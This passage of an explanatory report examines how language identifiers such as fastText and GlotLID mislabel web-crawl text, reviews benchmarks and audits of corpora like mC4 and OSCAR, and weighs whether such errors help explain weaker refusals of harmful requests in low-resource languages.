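# Language misidentification in web crawls and uneven AI safety across languages

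## What is language identification, and how could it affect safety training?

Language identification (LID) is the task of working out which language a text is in. A program called an identifier takes in a text and returns a language label. Developers of large language models rely on identifiers because much of their training text comes from web crawls, which are mass downloads of web pages in many languages. The crawl they use most is Common Crawl, a public archive. Pages with the same label form a corpus, and a model learns Swahili largely from whatever text its developer has labeled Swahili.

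Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues found in *CommonLID* (2026) that language identifiers still perform poorly on web text in many languages. Language models also refuse harmful requests less reliably in many languages with little digital text. The two groups of languages overlap, so incorrect language labels could be part of the reason for weak refusals. To judge whether they are, we need to know which stages of building a model use these labels.

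### One page from crawl to model

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes how almost 100 Common Crawl snapshots were turned into a training dataset of five billion documents in over 1,000 languages. Before any language is identified, a blocklist removes adult sites based only on their web addresses. A program then extracts the text from each page's HTML, and an identifier tests whether the text is English. About 40% of all documents score at least 0.65 for English and go to a separate English dataset. A page in Swahili should be among the other 60%.

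A broader identifier, GlotLID, now gives the page a label and a confidence score. If the label is Swahili and the score is above a cut-off, the page joins the Swahili corpus. Software removes near-duplicates within each language and then applies quality filters, such as checks on how often words repeat. Penedo and colleagues tune these filters to each language's own statistics, so a mislabeled page is also filtered with settings meant for another language.

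Other developers arrange these steps differently. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, uses the same English test with the same 0.65 cut-off to select its web text. For a Portuguese corpus, *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) adds a second round with GlotLID and a stricter cut-off of 0.87. Common Crawl itself records up to three detected languages for each page. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) uses this record to find Arabic pages, then checks them with another identifier because the record contained some false positives.

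The Swahili page can then end up in a model's training data. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes an open Swiss model trained on FineWeb2 and documents every stage of the process. The team dropped pages from sites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling and masked e-mail addresses and bank account numbers. They then applied a safety filter, meaning a rule or classifier that removes toxic, sexual or dangerous text from training data. They built toxicity classifiers for English, Chinese and seven European languages, and removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language. They had no such classifier for Swahili. For languages outside the 20 with the most data, they used the FineWeb2 text without adding any quality or toxicity filter of their own.

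In the next step, pretraining, Apertus learned to predict text from 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in 1,811 languages. A pretrained model can continue text but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant. Alignment training teaches it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. For Apertus, this training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from roughly four million examples, mostly requests paired with good answers, covering 149 languages. In preference alignment, several models wrote competing answers to the same prompts, and a reward model, trained to score answers, rated them. Training then favoured answers that ranked high against ten written by the fine-tuned model. On contested moral and political topics, another language model scored the answers instead, using a charter that includes refusing harmful requests.

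### How an identifier chooses a label

Many identifiers use fastText, a general text classifier that Joulin, Grave and colleagues introduced in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016). It is attractive because it is fast. On an ordinary processor, it could train on more than a billion words in under ten minutes and sort half a million sentences among 312,000 categories in under a minute. Penedo and colleagues judged identifiers based on the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, too slow and expensive for a crawl. The ready-made identifier on fastText's *Language identification* page is a 126-megabyte file that covers 176 languages. GlotLID uses the same design and has more than 2,000 labels.

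The basic unit is the character n-gram, a run of n consecutive characters. In GlotLID, as Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze explain in *GlotCC* (2024), the runs are two to five characters long. Each n-gram has a vector, a list of numbers that the program adjusted while it trained on texts with known labels. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, set out the calculation. The identifier adds up the vectors of a word's n-grams, plus one for the word itself if the word is frequent enough. It averages the word vectors into a single vector e for the whole text. Each language L also has a vector, b(L), and the dot product b(L)·e measures how well text and language match. A function called softmax turns the matches into probabilities:

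P(L) = exp(b(L)·e) ÷ the sum of exp(b(K)·e) over every language K

Radoła and colleagues report that GlotLID misidentified "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian. The identifier sums the vectors of each word's n-grams, which for "lady" include "la", "ad", "dy", "lad", "ady" and "lady", then averages the sums for all seven words. Norwegian was also its top choice for "same" and for "lady" on their own. Because the match for a text is the average of the matches for its words, two misleading words out of seven can change the result.

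Suppose, with invented figures, that the matches were 2.0 for Norwegian, 1.5 for English, 0 for Danish and negligible for everything else. Softmax gives Norwegian 0.57, English 0.35 and Danish 0.08. Whether the sentence is kept depends on the cut-off. Penedo and colleagues report that CC-100, an older web corpus, kept texts scoring above 0.5, and that another, mC4, required 0.7. The sentence would enter the Norwegian corpus with a cut-off of 0.5 and be discarded with one of 0.7. It would not reach the English corpus in either case, because a cut-off can only reject a label, not correct it.

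The example is a harder test than a typical web page. Radoła and colleagues found that GlotLID gave the right language an average score of 0.98 on clean test sentences, but 0.31 on single words. On a page of several hundred words, the rest of the text would usually outweigh two odd words. Burchell, in *Language identification for dataset building*, advises being extremely suspicious of texts shorter than about five to seven tokens.

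However long a text is, softmax always spreads its probability over the labels it has. A page in a language without a label therefore still receives one, often that of a closely related language. GlotLID has "undetermined" labels for scripts absent from its training data, and further labels for garbled text, to avoid assigning such text to a real language.

The right cut-off also varies by language. Penedo and colleagues set each language's cut-off at one standard deviation below the median score of its pages, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. In their trials with Swahili, a cut-off of about 0.3 produced the best model, and even that low cut-off removed almost 65% of the pages labelled Swahili.

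### Measuring labels and refusals

Three rates describe an identifier's errors for a given language. Precision is the share of texts labeled as that language that are actually in it. Recall is the share of texts in the language that receive the label. The false positive rate is the share of texts in other languages that receive the label. Researchers often also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

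Precision depends on how common a language is in the data, so it can be misleading for small languages. Kargaran and colleagues measured an average false positive rate of 0.000161 for GlotLID on FLORES-200, a benchmark of professionally translated sentences. If recall is 95%, then in a test with 1,000 sentences from each of 200 languages, GlotLID would correctly identify 950 sentences in a given language and mislabel about 32 others as that language, for a precision of 97%. At the same rates, in a set of ten million web pages with 1,000 in that language, it would correctly identify 950 pages and mislabel about 1,610 others, and precision would drop to 37%. For this reason, Burchell calls the false positive rate the key measure for building datasets. The mislabelled pages are contamination, which is text in a corpus that is not in the language on its label.

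"Low-resource language" broadly means a language with little digital text, but *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) analysed 150 papers that use the term and found no consensus on its definition. The most common criterion was a lack of data, sometimes raw text but more often labelled examples. Other criteria were missing software, few speakers and few experts. Quechua is considered low-resource even though it has millions of speakers. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, classify a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl and high-resource if it makes up more than 1%. Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba are low-resource by that rule.

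Harmful refusal, the rate at which a model declines harmful requests, should be high, and harmless refusal, the rate at which it declines harmless ones, should be low. Both rates are needed because a model that declined every request would have a perfect harmful refusal rate but be useless. Across three models, Aziz and colleagues measured harmful refusal of 87.9% in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

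### Four possible pathways

Wrong labels could contribute to such a gap in four ways.

1. A small language loses pages. If an identifier has no label for a language, Penedo and colleagues point out, the pipeline either discards the text or files it under another language. Where a label exists, low recall or a strict cut-off has a similar effect. The model then pretrains on less of the language and may understand requests in it too poorly to recognise a harmful one.

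2. The small language's corpus fills with other text. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) warns that wrongly labelled documents can severely contaminate the data for a language, above all a low-resource one. A developer who counts documents would overestimate how much of the language the model had learned from, and any decision to repeat or add data for that language would rest on the wrong number.

3. Pages meet the wrong safety filter, or none. In a pipeline like that of Apertus, a toxic French page under a Swahili label would escape the French toxicity classifier. A Swahili page under a Portuguese label would go to a classifier trained on Portuguese examples. Correct labels alone would not protect the Swahili corpus, though, since no classifier exists for it.

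4. Fine-tuning examples carry wrong language tags. A developer might believe that a dataset teaches refusal in Hausa when many of the examples filed as Hausa are in English or in a related language. The training would then be thinner in Hausa than the developer's own tally suggests.

Losing pages in a language, or gaining pages that are really in another, could weaken a model's general ability in that language, and the model might also refuse less reliably as a result. Faulty safety filtering or mistagged refusals would affect safety more directly, but only if they involve enough documents or examples to change the model's behavior.

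All of this is a causal hypothesis, and researchers have mostly studied its steps separately. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues measured the accuracy of eight identifiers against human labels. Aziz and colleagues measured refusals in finished models. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and lists several causes of weak safety, including uneven pretraining coverage and too little preference data written in the languages themselves. It does not list language identification, but this is weak evidence against a link because the review's searches combined terms for language models with terms for safety, which would seldom match research on identifiers alone.

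Scarce text and scarce safety data are serious alternatives to misidentification as explanations for uneven safety across languages. If little Swahili text exists online, a model could be weak in Swahili even if every page were labeled correctly. A shortage of safety data could cause problems at a later stage of training. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) notes that open multilingual safety data remains scarce and that developers usually cover low-resource languages by simple translation, without adapting the examples to local culture. A model might therefore read Yoruba fairly well but have seen few training examples of refusing harmful requests in Yoruba.

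These explanations are hard to separate by comparing languages, because scarce text also makes identifiers less accurate. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues report that for most low-resource languages in the widest-coverage identifiers, the main source of training text is religious, which is a poor match for the text on shopping, forum and news sites. A language with little text is therefore likely to have bad labels, little pretraining data and few safety examples. Labelling errors could then correlate strongly with missed refusals even if they did not cause them. A cleaner comparison would train two models on the same crawl with different labels, give both the same alignment training, and count refusals.

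## Why do language identifiers that pass their tests fail on web pages?

One reason is rarity. As the GlotLID example above showed, an error rate that looks negligible on a balanced test can fill a small language's corpus with other text. The size of the effect depends on p, the language's share of all pages; R, the identifier's recall for it; and F, its false positive rate. A fraction pR of the crawl is in the language and gets the right label. A fraction (1 − p)F is in other languages and gets that label anyway. Therefore:

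precision = pR ÷ (pR + (1 − p)F)

If a crawl has a billion pages and 10,000 are in the target language, an identifier with 95% recall correctly labels 9,500 of them. If its false-positive rate F is 0.1%, it also gives that label to about a million other pages, so its precision is about 1%. If F is 0.006%, the false positives drop to about 60,000 and precision rises to about 14%.

Both rates are realistic. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues measured them as GlotLID's average false positive rates, 0.1% over 76 widely supported languages and 0.006% over 1,351. A mislabelled line is a false positive for only one label, so the average rate falls as the number of labels grows, even if the share of mislabelled lines stays the same. The lower figure therefore does not mean that GlotLID is better at rare languages.

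For nine in ten pages in this example to be correct, the false positive rate F would have to be about one in a million. Ordinary benchmarks are too small to measure a rate that low. *Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think* (Burchell, Birch and colleagues, 2024) used a version of FLORES-200 with about 203,000 sentences. On that benchmark, an identifier with this rate would make an average of 0.2 false positives per language. An identifier with ten times the rate would make about two. That would still look excellent, but half of its crawled corpus would be in other languages.

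An average rate also doesn't show which languages the errors come from. Suppose English makes up 40% of the billion pages and an identifier labels 0.5% of the English pages as Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole. That alone puts two million English pages in the Pidgin corpus. Penedo and colleagues note that a small language that looks unlike any large one will often have a low false positive rate, but if it has a large close relative, the identifier can mistake the relative's pages for it because the two languages share their most common n-grams.

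Making the identifier take rarity into account does not solve the problem, as Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026) show with an example in *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?*. By Bayes' rule, a language's score is the probability of the text in that language multiplied by the language's share of all text. If English makes up 40% of all text and a rare language makes up one millionth, and a text is a hundred times as probable in the rare language, English still scores 4,000 times higher. The identifier would miss almost every text in the rare language, and its overall accuracy would barely change.

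Developers therefore tend to give rare languages more weight in training than they have on the web, which recovers their pages but also produces more false positives. Dent and colleagues argue for using context instead. Louisiana Creole, for example, is rare worldwide but common in a Facebook group devoted to it. CLD2, an older identifier from Google, accepted hints such as a page's address or its expected language, but fastText has no easy way to use them.

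### A crawl of 100 billion documents

*Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) was the first large demonstration of the problem. The team, at Google, wanted a web corpus in a thousand languages. They trained identifiers on up to 1,629 languages, with equal amounts of data for each, and the largest reached a median F1 of 97.9% on held-out text. But a trial crawl with a 648-language identifier produced very noisy corpora. To isolate the causes, the team ran a 224-language identifier, with a median F1 of 96.8%, over about 100 billion documents. They kept a sentence only if its label matched the most common label in its document.

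People who spoke each language, or a close relative of it, then read samples from 17 of the resulting corpora. In the median corpus, only about 5% of the sentences were in the labeled language. The figure was 2% for Swiss German, 1% for Zhuang and zero for Guinea-Bissau Creole, but 49% for Twi and 98.8% for Divehi, which has its own script. Seventeen corpora are a small sample, but the choice of languages can't plausibly explain the gap between these figures and the test scores.

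Much of the unwanted text was hardly language at all. Caswell and colleagues estimated how much with simple pattern searches:

| Label on the corpus | What the search found | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Dimli | HTML code | 93.1% |
| Varhadi | garbled text from PDF files | 90.8% |
| Lambadi | letters separated by spaces | 72.1% |
| Oromo | the English word "essay" | 64.4% |
| Bodo | repeated letters or strings | 50.9% |
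| Fula | web addresses | 44.5% |

The Oromo corpus shows how character n-grams produce such results. Oromo is an Ethiopian language that looks nothing like English, but "essa" is one of the five most common four-letter sequences in its training text. English pages offering essay help contain that sequence repeatedly, and half of the sentences in the "Oromo" corpus contained the word "essay" at least three times. Words stretched for emphasis have a similar effect, because each extra copy of an n-gram adds evidence for the same language. Spaces between letters destroy the normal n-grams, and most of the "Chechen" corpus was Russian written this way.

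The text labeled as each small language tended to contain its own kind of junk. An identifier with no label for damaged PDFs has to label them as some language, and the same n-grams will usually lead it to the same one each time. If that language were English, nobody would notice the errors among billions of real English pages. But the text labeled Varhadi contained far more garbled text than real sentences. GlotLID has labels for garbled text, which may help it avoid some of these errors.

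A distinctive script does not always prevent misidentification. Some Cherokee characters resemble Latin letters, and people use them to decorate English words. Only 16% of the "Cherokee" corpus was actually in Cherokee.

Other errors involved real sentences in the wrong language. Most of the "Uyghur" corpus was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, because the identifier's training data had those two languages only in Cyrillic. Nigerian Pidgin was hard to distinguish from English, even though the identifier had labels for both, because some text, such as "Born August 28, 1991", is identical in both languages.

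The training text also had errors. Chechen uses a letter called the palochka, which many keyboards lack. The people who wrote the project's Chechen sentences typed the digit 1 instead, so the identifier may handle correctly spelled Chechen poorly.

### Testing identifiers on labelled web text

In 2020 no large test set of web text existed, so Caswell and colleagues had to ask people to read their corpora. CommonLID, a benchmark that Ortiz Suarez and colleagues released in 2026, partly fills that gap. More than eighty annotators marked the language of lines from Common Crawl and from MADLAD-400, another web corpus. The benchmark has 373,230 lines in 109 languages, averaging 216 characters per line.

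The team ran eight identifiers on CommonLID and five other test sets, the cleanest of which is FLORES+, an extended version of FLORES-200. Each identifier gets two F1 scores, both weighting languages equally. The "covered" score averages only the languages the identifier has a label for, while the "all" score also includes the rest as zeros. GlotLID has labels for 96 of CommonLID's 109 languages, so its covered score of 68.6 becomes an all score of 68.6 × 96 ÷ 109, or 60.4.

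| Identifier | FLORES+, covered | CommonLID, covered | CommonLID languages covered | CommonLID, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 | 96 | 60.4 |
| fastText (Meta's version) | 92.2 | 72.6 | 74 | 49.3 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 76 | 47.4 |
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 | 68 | 49.5 |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 | 57.8 | 86 | 46.4 |
| Franc | 80.4 | 61.3 | 70 | 39.3 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 55 | 34.3 |
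| AfroLID | 67.9 | 43.5 | 23 | 9.2 |

The "all" score penalises specialists such as AfroLID, which covers almost only African languages. The "covered" score favours identifiers that cover only easier languages, so CLD2's 79.3 does not prove that it handles web text better than GlotLID. On the 76 languages that seven of the identifiers share, GlotLID leads CLD2 by 91.6 to 84.7, but that comparison pools all six test sets, including the clean ones. CLD2 does have one relevant advantage, because its developers trained it on web pages.

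GlotLID's fall from 96.5 to 68.6, the most striking result in the table, probably overstates how much worse it does on web text. The two scores cover different languages, 204 in FLORES+ and 96 in CommonLID. Some CommonLID classes are also tiny. Of the 109 classes, 31 have no more than 100 lines, and Polish has only one. If GlotLID labelled that line correctly but also labelled two of the other 373,229 lines as Polish, its F1 for Polish would be 50%. Polish counts as much in the average as Uzbek, which has 43,189 lines.

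Some apparent errors may be differences in naming. CommonLID has separate labels for Arabic and Standard Arabic, and two for Swahili. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic matching of language codes can miss such equivalents. The human labels are sometimes wrong too. One of the paper's ten examples of GlotLID's mistakes is a line about religious freedom for Uyghurs, which an annotator marked as Uzbek and GlotLID marked as Uyghur. The line appears to be Uyghur in Latin letters. Only 12.9% of lines had a second annotator who could catch such mistakes, although annotators seldom disagreed on those lines.

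The FLORES+ score may also be too high. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested on the development portion of FLORES+, and according to *ConLID* (2025), which presents another identifier, GlotLID's training corpus includes the development portion of FLORES-200. The inflation is probably small, because *OpenLID-v3* reports near-perfect GlotLID scores for the Scandinavian languages on the other portion too.

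Overlap between training and test data matters more on other tests. Franc's developer trained it on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and it scores 95.9 on them but 61.3 on CommonLID. GlotLID scores 93.0 on Bible text, which makes up most of its training data for many small languages. For the smallest languages, all the available text is already in the training data. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently evaluate language identification for them meaningfully.

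CommonLID's makers acknowledge that it is biased in the other direction. Annotators could not search the whole web for Ligurian or Kikuyu, so they read pages that fastText, OpenLID or GlotLID had already picked out, plus pages from MADLAD-400, which was also built using an identifier. Pages that all of these tools missed never reached an annotator, so measured recall is probably too high. The team also removed short and noisy documents, lines of fewer than ten characters, and short lines made up of numbers, addresses or emoji. This cleaning would have removed much of the junk that filled Caswell and colleagues' corpora. The proportions of languages in CommonLID also don't match those of the web, so the rarity problem adds to the errors it measures.

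The remaining errors often involve text with few ordinary words. GlotLID labelled a list of football clubs as Banjar, a language of Borneo, and the title of a Fauré piano quartet as Afrikaans. When they announced the benchmark, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues gave other examples, including an English citation of a Nigerian news article labelled as Dagbani, a language of Ghana, and the headings of a French accommodation review labelled as Maltese. Such fragments are much more common on web pages than in professionally translated test sentences.

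### Would a large language model do better?

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also asked four OpenAI models to identify languages, using about 15,000 samples drawn from the test sets. GPT-5 did best. On the 76 widely supported languages it nearly matched GlotLID, with an F1 of 91.8 against 93.5. Over 1,351 languages it scored 70.3 against 90.0. On African languages it scored 66.6 against 90.6, a gap of 24 points, or about 26% in relative terms. The paper's text gives this gap as 30%, which matches neither figure.

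GlotLID had an advantage here, since the samples came partly from Bible text similar to its training data. Large language models were also improving quickly. GPT-4o had scored 57.3 on the African languages, and an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, cited in *What Language is This?* (2026), found that ChatGPT scored near zero on more than half of 670 languages. Models newer than GPT-5 may have narrowed the gap further. The more lasting objection to using these models is the computing power they need, because a crawl contains billions of pages and GPT-5 needs orders of magnitude more per page than GlotLID.

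### Training on scripture, testing on tweets

CommonLID cannot separate the effect of web text from the effects of its particular languages and labels. Van der Goot (2025) provides clearer evidence in *Identifying Open Challenges in Language Identification* because he trained five kinds of identifier from scratch and varied one condition at a time, including the number of languages, the number of scripts and the source of the text.

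Changing the source of the text lowered accuracy the most. A fastText identifier trained on religious text was right 98.1% of the time on other religious text, but its accuracy was 85.2% on Wikipedia, 84.1% on news, 72.3% on the human rights declaration and 68.8% on social media. The broadest identifiers rely on religious training text for most small languages, so they face a similar mismatch on a web crawl. Adding Wikipedia and news to the training data raised accuracy on social media only to 72.4%.

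The identifier's design also matters. A naive Bayes classifier, an older and simpler statistical method, scored 82.6% on social media after training on the same religious text, about 14 points better than fastText. Increasing the number of languages from 1,000 to 2,034 made little difference by comparison, lowering fastText's accuracy from 95.1% to 93.4%.

The narrowness of the training text is also a bigger obstacle than its quantity. Van der Goot found that 1,000 samples per language, of up to 100 characters each, were enough for high accuracy. The identifier in *What Language is This?* reached 93% with only 50 samples per language. A Bible translation supplies far more text than that, so for a language with little else in digital form, an identifier can do well on a test and badly on a forum page.

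Better test data are hard to build because labelling text in hundreds of small languages takes people who can read them. Dent and colleagues observe that researchers usually start from existing collections instead, which contain the kinds of text on which identification already works. Those collections also have errors. Van der Goot found programming code in the training text for Yakkha, a language of Nepal, and his identifier then applied the Yakkha label far too often. The codes for two other languages, Dai and Daai, had probably been swapped.

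### Close relatives

In van der Goot's largest experiment, 67.1% of errors were between two languages of the same family, and 96.7% were between two that use the same script. The second figure is less informative than it looks, because so many languages use Latin letters.

Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian are hard to tell apart, since speakers of one can mostly understand the others. *OpenLID-v3* tests identifiers on 2,600 sentences from parliamentary debates, of which 153 are Bosnian. GlotLID's recall for Bosnian was 43.8%, and it also labelled 26% of the Croatian and Serbian sentences as Bosnian. Its precision for Bosnian was under 10%, as the formula predicts for a language that makes up 6% of the sentences. An average across all languages hides results like this because most pairs of languages are easy to tell apart.

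Human readers can often tell Serbian from Bosnian and Croatian by a single vowel. "Milk" is *mleko* in standard Serbian and *mlijeko* in the other two. The identifiers frequently mislabelled sentences despite this clue when the sentences also contained words that Bosnian shares with Serbian but not with Croatian. In samples of the mislabelled sentences, the team judged that about 20% had no clear marker of any of the three languages, so even a native speaker might have to guess. Another 22% had clear markers, but the identifiers mislabelled them for no obvious reason. Better identifiers could in principle correct the errors in the second group but not those in the first.

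### Languages without a label

OpenLID-v2 had a label for Serbian in Cyrillic but none for Serbian in Latin letters, so it labeled Latin-script Serbian as Bosnian or Croatian. As a result, half of the text labeled Bosnian that inspectors checked in HPLT 3.0, a large web dataset, was Serbian.

The same gap can make a test misleading. OpenLID-v2 labelled 31% of the "Occitan" samples in the human rights declaration as Ligurian, another Romance language. *OpenLID-v3* traces this to mislabelled test data. Four of the seven "Occitan" translations were in Francoprovençal, a separate language that OpenLID-v2 had no label for and so could not identify correctly.

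Dent and colleagues typed a sentence of Louisiana Creole into Google Translate, which has no label for the language. The tool identified the sentence as Bambara, a language of Mali, and produced a nonsensical translation. Users can change the detected language, but only to another language on the menu.

An identifier can have a label for a language and still miss pages written in it. Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Rare Languages in Common Crawl Data is a Needles-in-a-Haystack Problem*, point out that GlotCC, a web corpus built with GlotLID, contains only 49 pages in Réunion Creole. They consider this far too few for a language with a lively online community, and blame methods designed for common languages. But some of the shortfall could be because communities like this may write mainly on social media that a public crawl does not reach.

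### Pages in two languages and disputed boundaries

Most identifiers assume that each text is in one language, but many people mix languages, even within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. Burchell and colleagues adapted OpenLID to return every language that scored above 0.3. The adapted version returned exactly the right language or languages for 93% of single-language sentences, but for fewer than 4% of mixed sentences from six language pairs.

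Softmax is part of the reason, because two languages can both pass the cut-off only if they share the total probability fairly evenly, and usually one dominates. In a set of 376 mostly mixed Turkish and English posts, OpenLID detected the Turkish 95% of the time and the English 3% of the time. In a corpus built this way, most of the posts would end up under Turkish, with the English still in them, and some would end up under other languages. OpenLID labelled one post as Latvian that ended with "cool kids of bursaaaaa", after the Turkish city of Bursa, probably because of the repeated letters.

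Burchell and colleagues then tried a classifier that scores each language independently. It found more of the mixed sentences, up to 15% in the Indonesian and English set, but it also reported more languages that were not in the text. The researchers doubt that character n-grams can detect short switches between languages at all.

Some texts have no single correct label. A Norwegian speaker who rechecked a set of Nynorsk samples found that 40% were also valid Bokmål, the other written standard of Norwegian. A Spanish sentence containing the word "senior" may be a mixture of Spanish and English, or Spanish with a borrowed word, and experts disagree about how to distinguish the two. Annotators gave some CommonLID lines two different labels, and in more than half of these cases both labels were for kinds of Arabic.

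Developers have to decide how finely to divide such languages, and the decision changes the error rate. *Robust Language Identification for Romansh Varieties* (2026) notes that existing broad identifiers either leave out Romansh, a language of Switzerland, or treat its varieties as one language. Grouping the varieties is a problem only for someone who needs text in a particular one. OpenLID-v3 merges eight Arabic dialects into a single label, so confusing two of them no longer counts as an error, but developers can't use the label to tell how much of an Arabic corpus is Egyptian or Moroccan.

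## What have audits found in web corpora for small languages?

An audit directly measures how much mislabelled text reaches a training corpus, which test scores only suggest. People read a random sample of the corpus and record what is in it. Caswell and colleagues audited 17 private Google corpora in 2020. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues audited 205 corpora from five public collections in *Quality at a Glance* (2021).

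Two of the collections, OSCAR and mC4, contain ordinary text sorted by language, and developers have trained language models on both. CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix contain pairs of sentences that should be translations of each other, and one of the two is usually in English.

Fifty-one volunteers took part, and between them they knew about 70 languages well. For each corpus, a volunteer read about 100 random lines, or every line if the corpus was smaller than that. A line could be anything from one word to a short paragraph, and the volunteer gave it one of four main codes:

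- correct, with separate marks for short phrases and boilerplate
- wrong language
- not language, such as garbled characters or a bare name
- incorrect translation, for sentence pairs only

Volunteers also flagged offensive and pornographic lines. Their instructions were lenient, and a line counted as correct if most of it was in the right language, so the results are an upper bound on quality.

Some volunteers coded samples in languages they did not speak. They looked up words in dictionaries or searched the web for the whole sentence, which often led to a page that named its language. To test this approach, Kreutzer and colleagues had non-speakers recode some samples that speakers had already coded. The speakers and non-speakers agreed on 98% of lines in OSCAR but only 66% in CCAligned, where they also had to judge translations.

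### Corpora without a correct sentence

In 87 of the 205 corpora, fewer than half of the sampled lines were correct, and in 15 none were. Nine of those 15 corpora had fewer than 100 lines, which makes the second result less alarming. Seven were in OSCAR and had 207 lines in total. OSCAR's corpora for Central Bikol and Chavacano, two languages of the Philippines, had one line each.

The other six were much larger. CCAligned had 88,000 sentence pairs labelled as Wolof and 5.6 million labelled as Arabic in Latin letters, and neither sample contained a correct pair. But in all six, volunteers coded no more than 9% of the pairs as wrong language. Most of the rest were mistranslations or not language. The text that was not language is partly an identification error, because language identifiers labelled it as a language.

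### Why the averages looked healthy

Kreutzer and colleagues averaged their results in two ways, once giving every language equal weight and once weighting each language by the size of its corpus.

| Collection | Correct: equal weight / by size | Wrong language: equal weight / by size | Pornographic: equal weight / by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 29.3% / 53.5% | 9.4% / 3.6% | 5.30% / 2.86% |
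| ParaCrawl | 76.1% / 83.0% | 3.4% / 1.0% | 0.63% / 0.33% |
| WikiMatrix | 23.7% / 50.6% | 6.1% / 1.4% | 0% / 0% |
| OSCAR | 87.2% / 98.7% | 6.3% / 0.5% | 0.48% / 1.63% |
| mC4 | 72.4% / 92.7% | 16.0% / 2.3% | 0.36% / 0.08% |

In mC4, the share of text in the wrong language is 16.0% by the first method and 2.3% by the second. Suppose the corpus for language L has s(L) sentences and a share w(L) of them are in the wrong language. The two averages are then:

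equal weight = the sum of w(L) ÷ the number of languages

by size = the sum of s(L) × w(L) ÷ the sum of s(L)

mC4 has 3.08 billion English sentences and 326,000 labelled as Shona, a language of Zimbabwe and Mozambique. English therefore counts more than 9,400 times as much in the second average. About 1% of the English sample was in the wrong language, against 58% of the Shona sample.

Kreutzer and colleagues use the same effect to explain why nobody had reported the problem. A random sentence from mC4 has more than a 63% chance of coming from one of eight large languages, all with nearly perfect corpora. Developers who check a random sample, or test the finished model mainly in large languages, are unlikely to notice that most of the "Shona" is something else. The 2.3% figure is a reasonable estimate of how much of a model's training data would be in the wrong language if it trained on all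 the audited text. But how well the model learns Shona depends on the Shona corpus, and the average for the whole collection doesn't show how much of that corpus is in the wrong language.

The 16.0% is not an estimate for all of mC4's languages, because Kreutzer and colleagues chose the smallest corpora in each collection, plus languages for which they had a reader. They also included four mC4 corpora of Bulgarian, Chinese, Japanese and Russian in Latin letters, in which 35% to 64% of lines were in the wrong language. Without those four, the average would be about three percentage points lower. The average also weights corpora only roughly equally. The published totals match a pooling of all the sampled lines, so a corpus with ten lines counted for less than one with 100.

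Much of the text labeled Shona was Kinyarwanda, a related language of Rwanda, and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi, an unrelated language of Ghana. CLD3, the identifier used for mC4, had no label for Kinyarwanda or Twi. The missing-label problem therefore also affected corpora that anyone could download and train on.

Smaller corpora were usually worse, but size did not reliably predict quality. The rank correlation between a corpus's size and its share of correct lines was 0.66 in mC4 and 0.37 in OSCAR. The smallest mC4 corpus that the volunteers read was Yoruba, and 85% of its sample was correct. The Marathi corpus had 7.8 million sentences, and half of its sample was in the wrong language. OSCAR had less wrong-language text overall, perhaps because its developers identified the language of each line rather than of each page.

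### Where the explicit text was

Pornographic text was more common in the smaller corpora of mC4 and CCAligned, but in the larger corpora of OSCAR. Weighting by corpus size lowers its share in mC4 and CCAligned and raises it from 0.48% to 1.63% in OSCAR. In CCAligned, it made up 24% of the Oromo sample and 18% of the Wolof sample, but also 14% of the Latvian sample.

Volunteers flagged only 17 lines in OSCAR: five in French, four in Dutch, three in Spanish, two in Italian and one each in Chinese, English and Telugu. Because English is so large, its single line accounts for more than two fifths of the weighted figure of 1.63%. Without that line the weighted figure would be about 0.9%, still well above the unweighted one. Explicit text in OSCAR was therefore mostly in large languages, where identifiers are usually accurate. The two collections were also filtered differently, since mC4's developers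 removed pages containing words from a list of obscenities, while OSCAR's developers did no filtering beyond identifying the language.

### Labels that were wrong as names

A label can also be wrong because someone chose the wrong code for a language. OSCAR's corpus for Tosk Albanian is actually in Alemannic, a group of German dialects. Alemannic Wikipedia uses the code that officially belongs to Tosk Albanian, so tools trained on Wikipedia, including fastText's identifier, use the wrong code too.

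Kreutzer and colleagues also checked the language codes in JW300, a collection of translations from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses. All 48 corpora with sign language codes contain written text in an unrelated language, mostly English or Spanish, probably because the pages had videos with sign language interpreters. The "Zambian Sign Language" corpus pairs English sentences with copies of themselves. A more accurate language identifier would not correct such errors unless somebody also checked the codes.

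These corpora could also give a false impression of progress, which Kreutzer and colleagues call "representation washing". A collection that lists 166 languages looks inclusive even if some of its corpora are unusable. If a model then does badly in a language whose corpus is unusable, researchers may conclude that the language is hard to learn.

### Have newer corpora improved?

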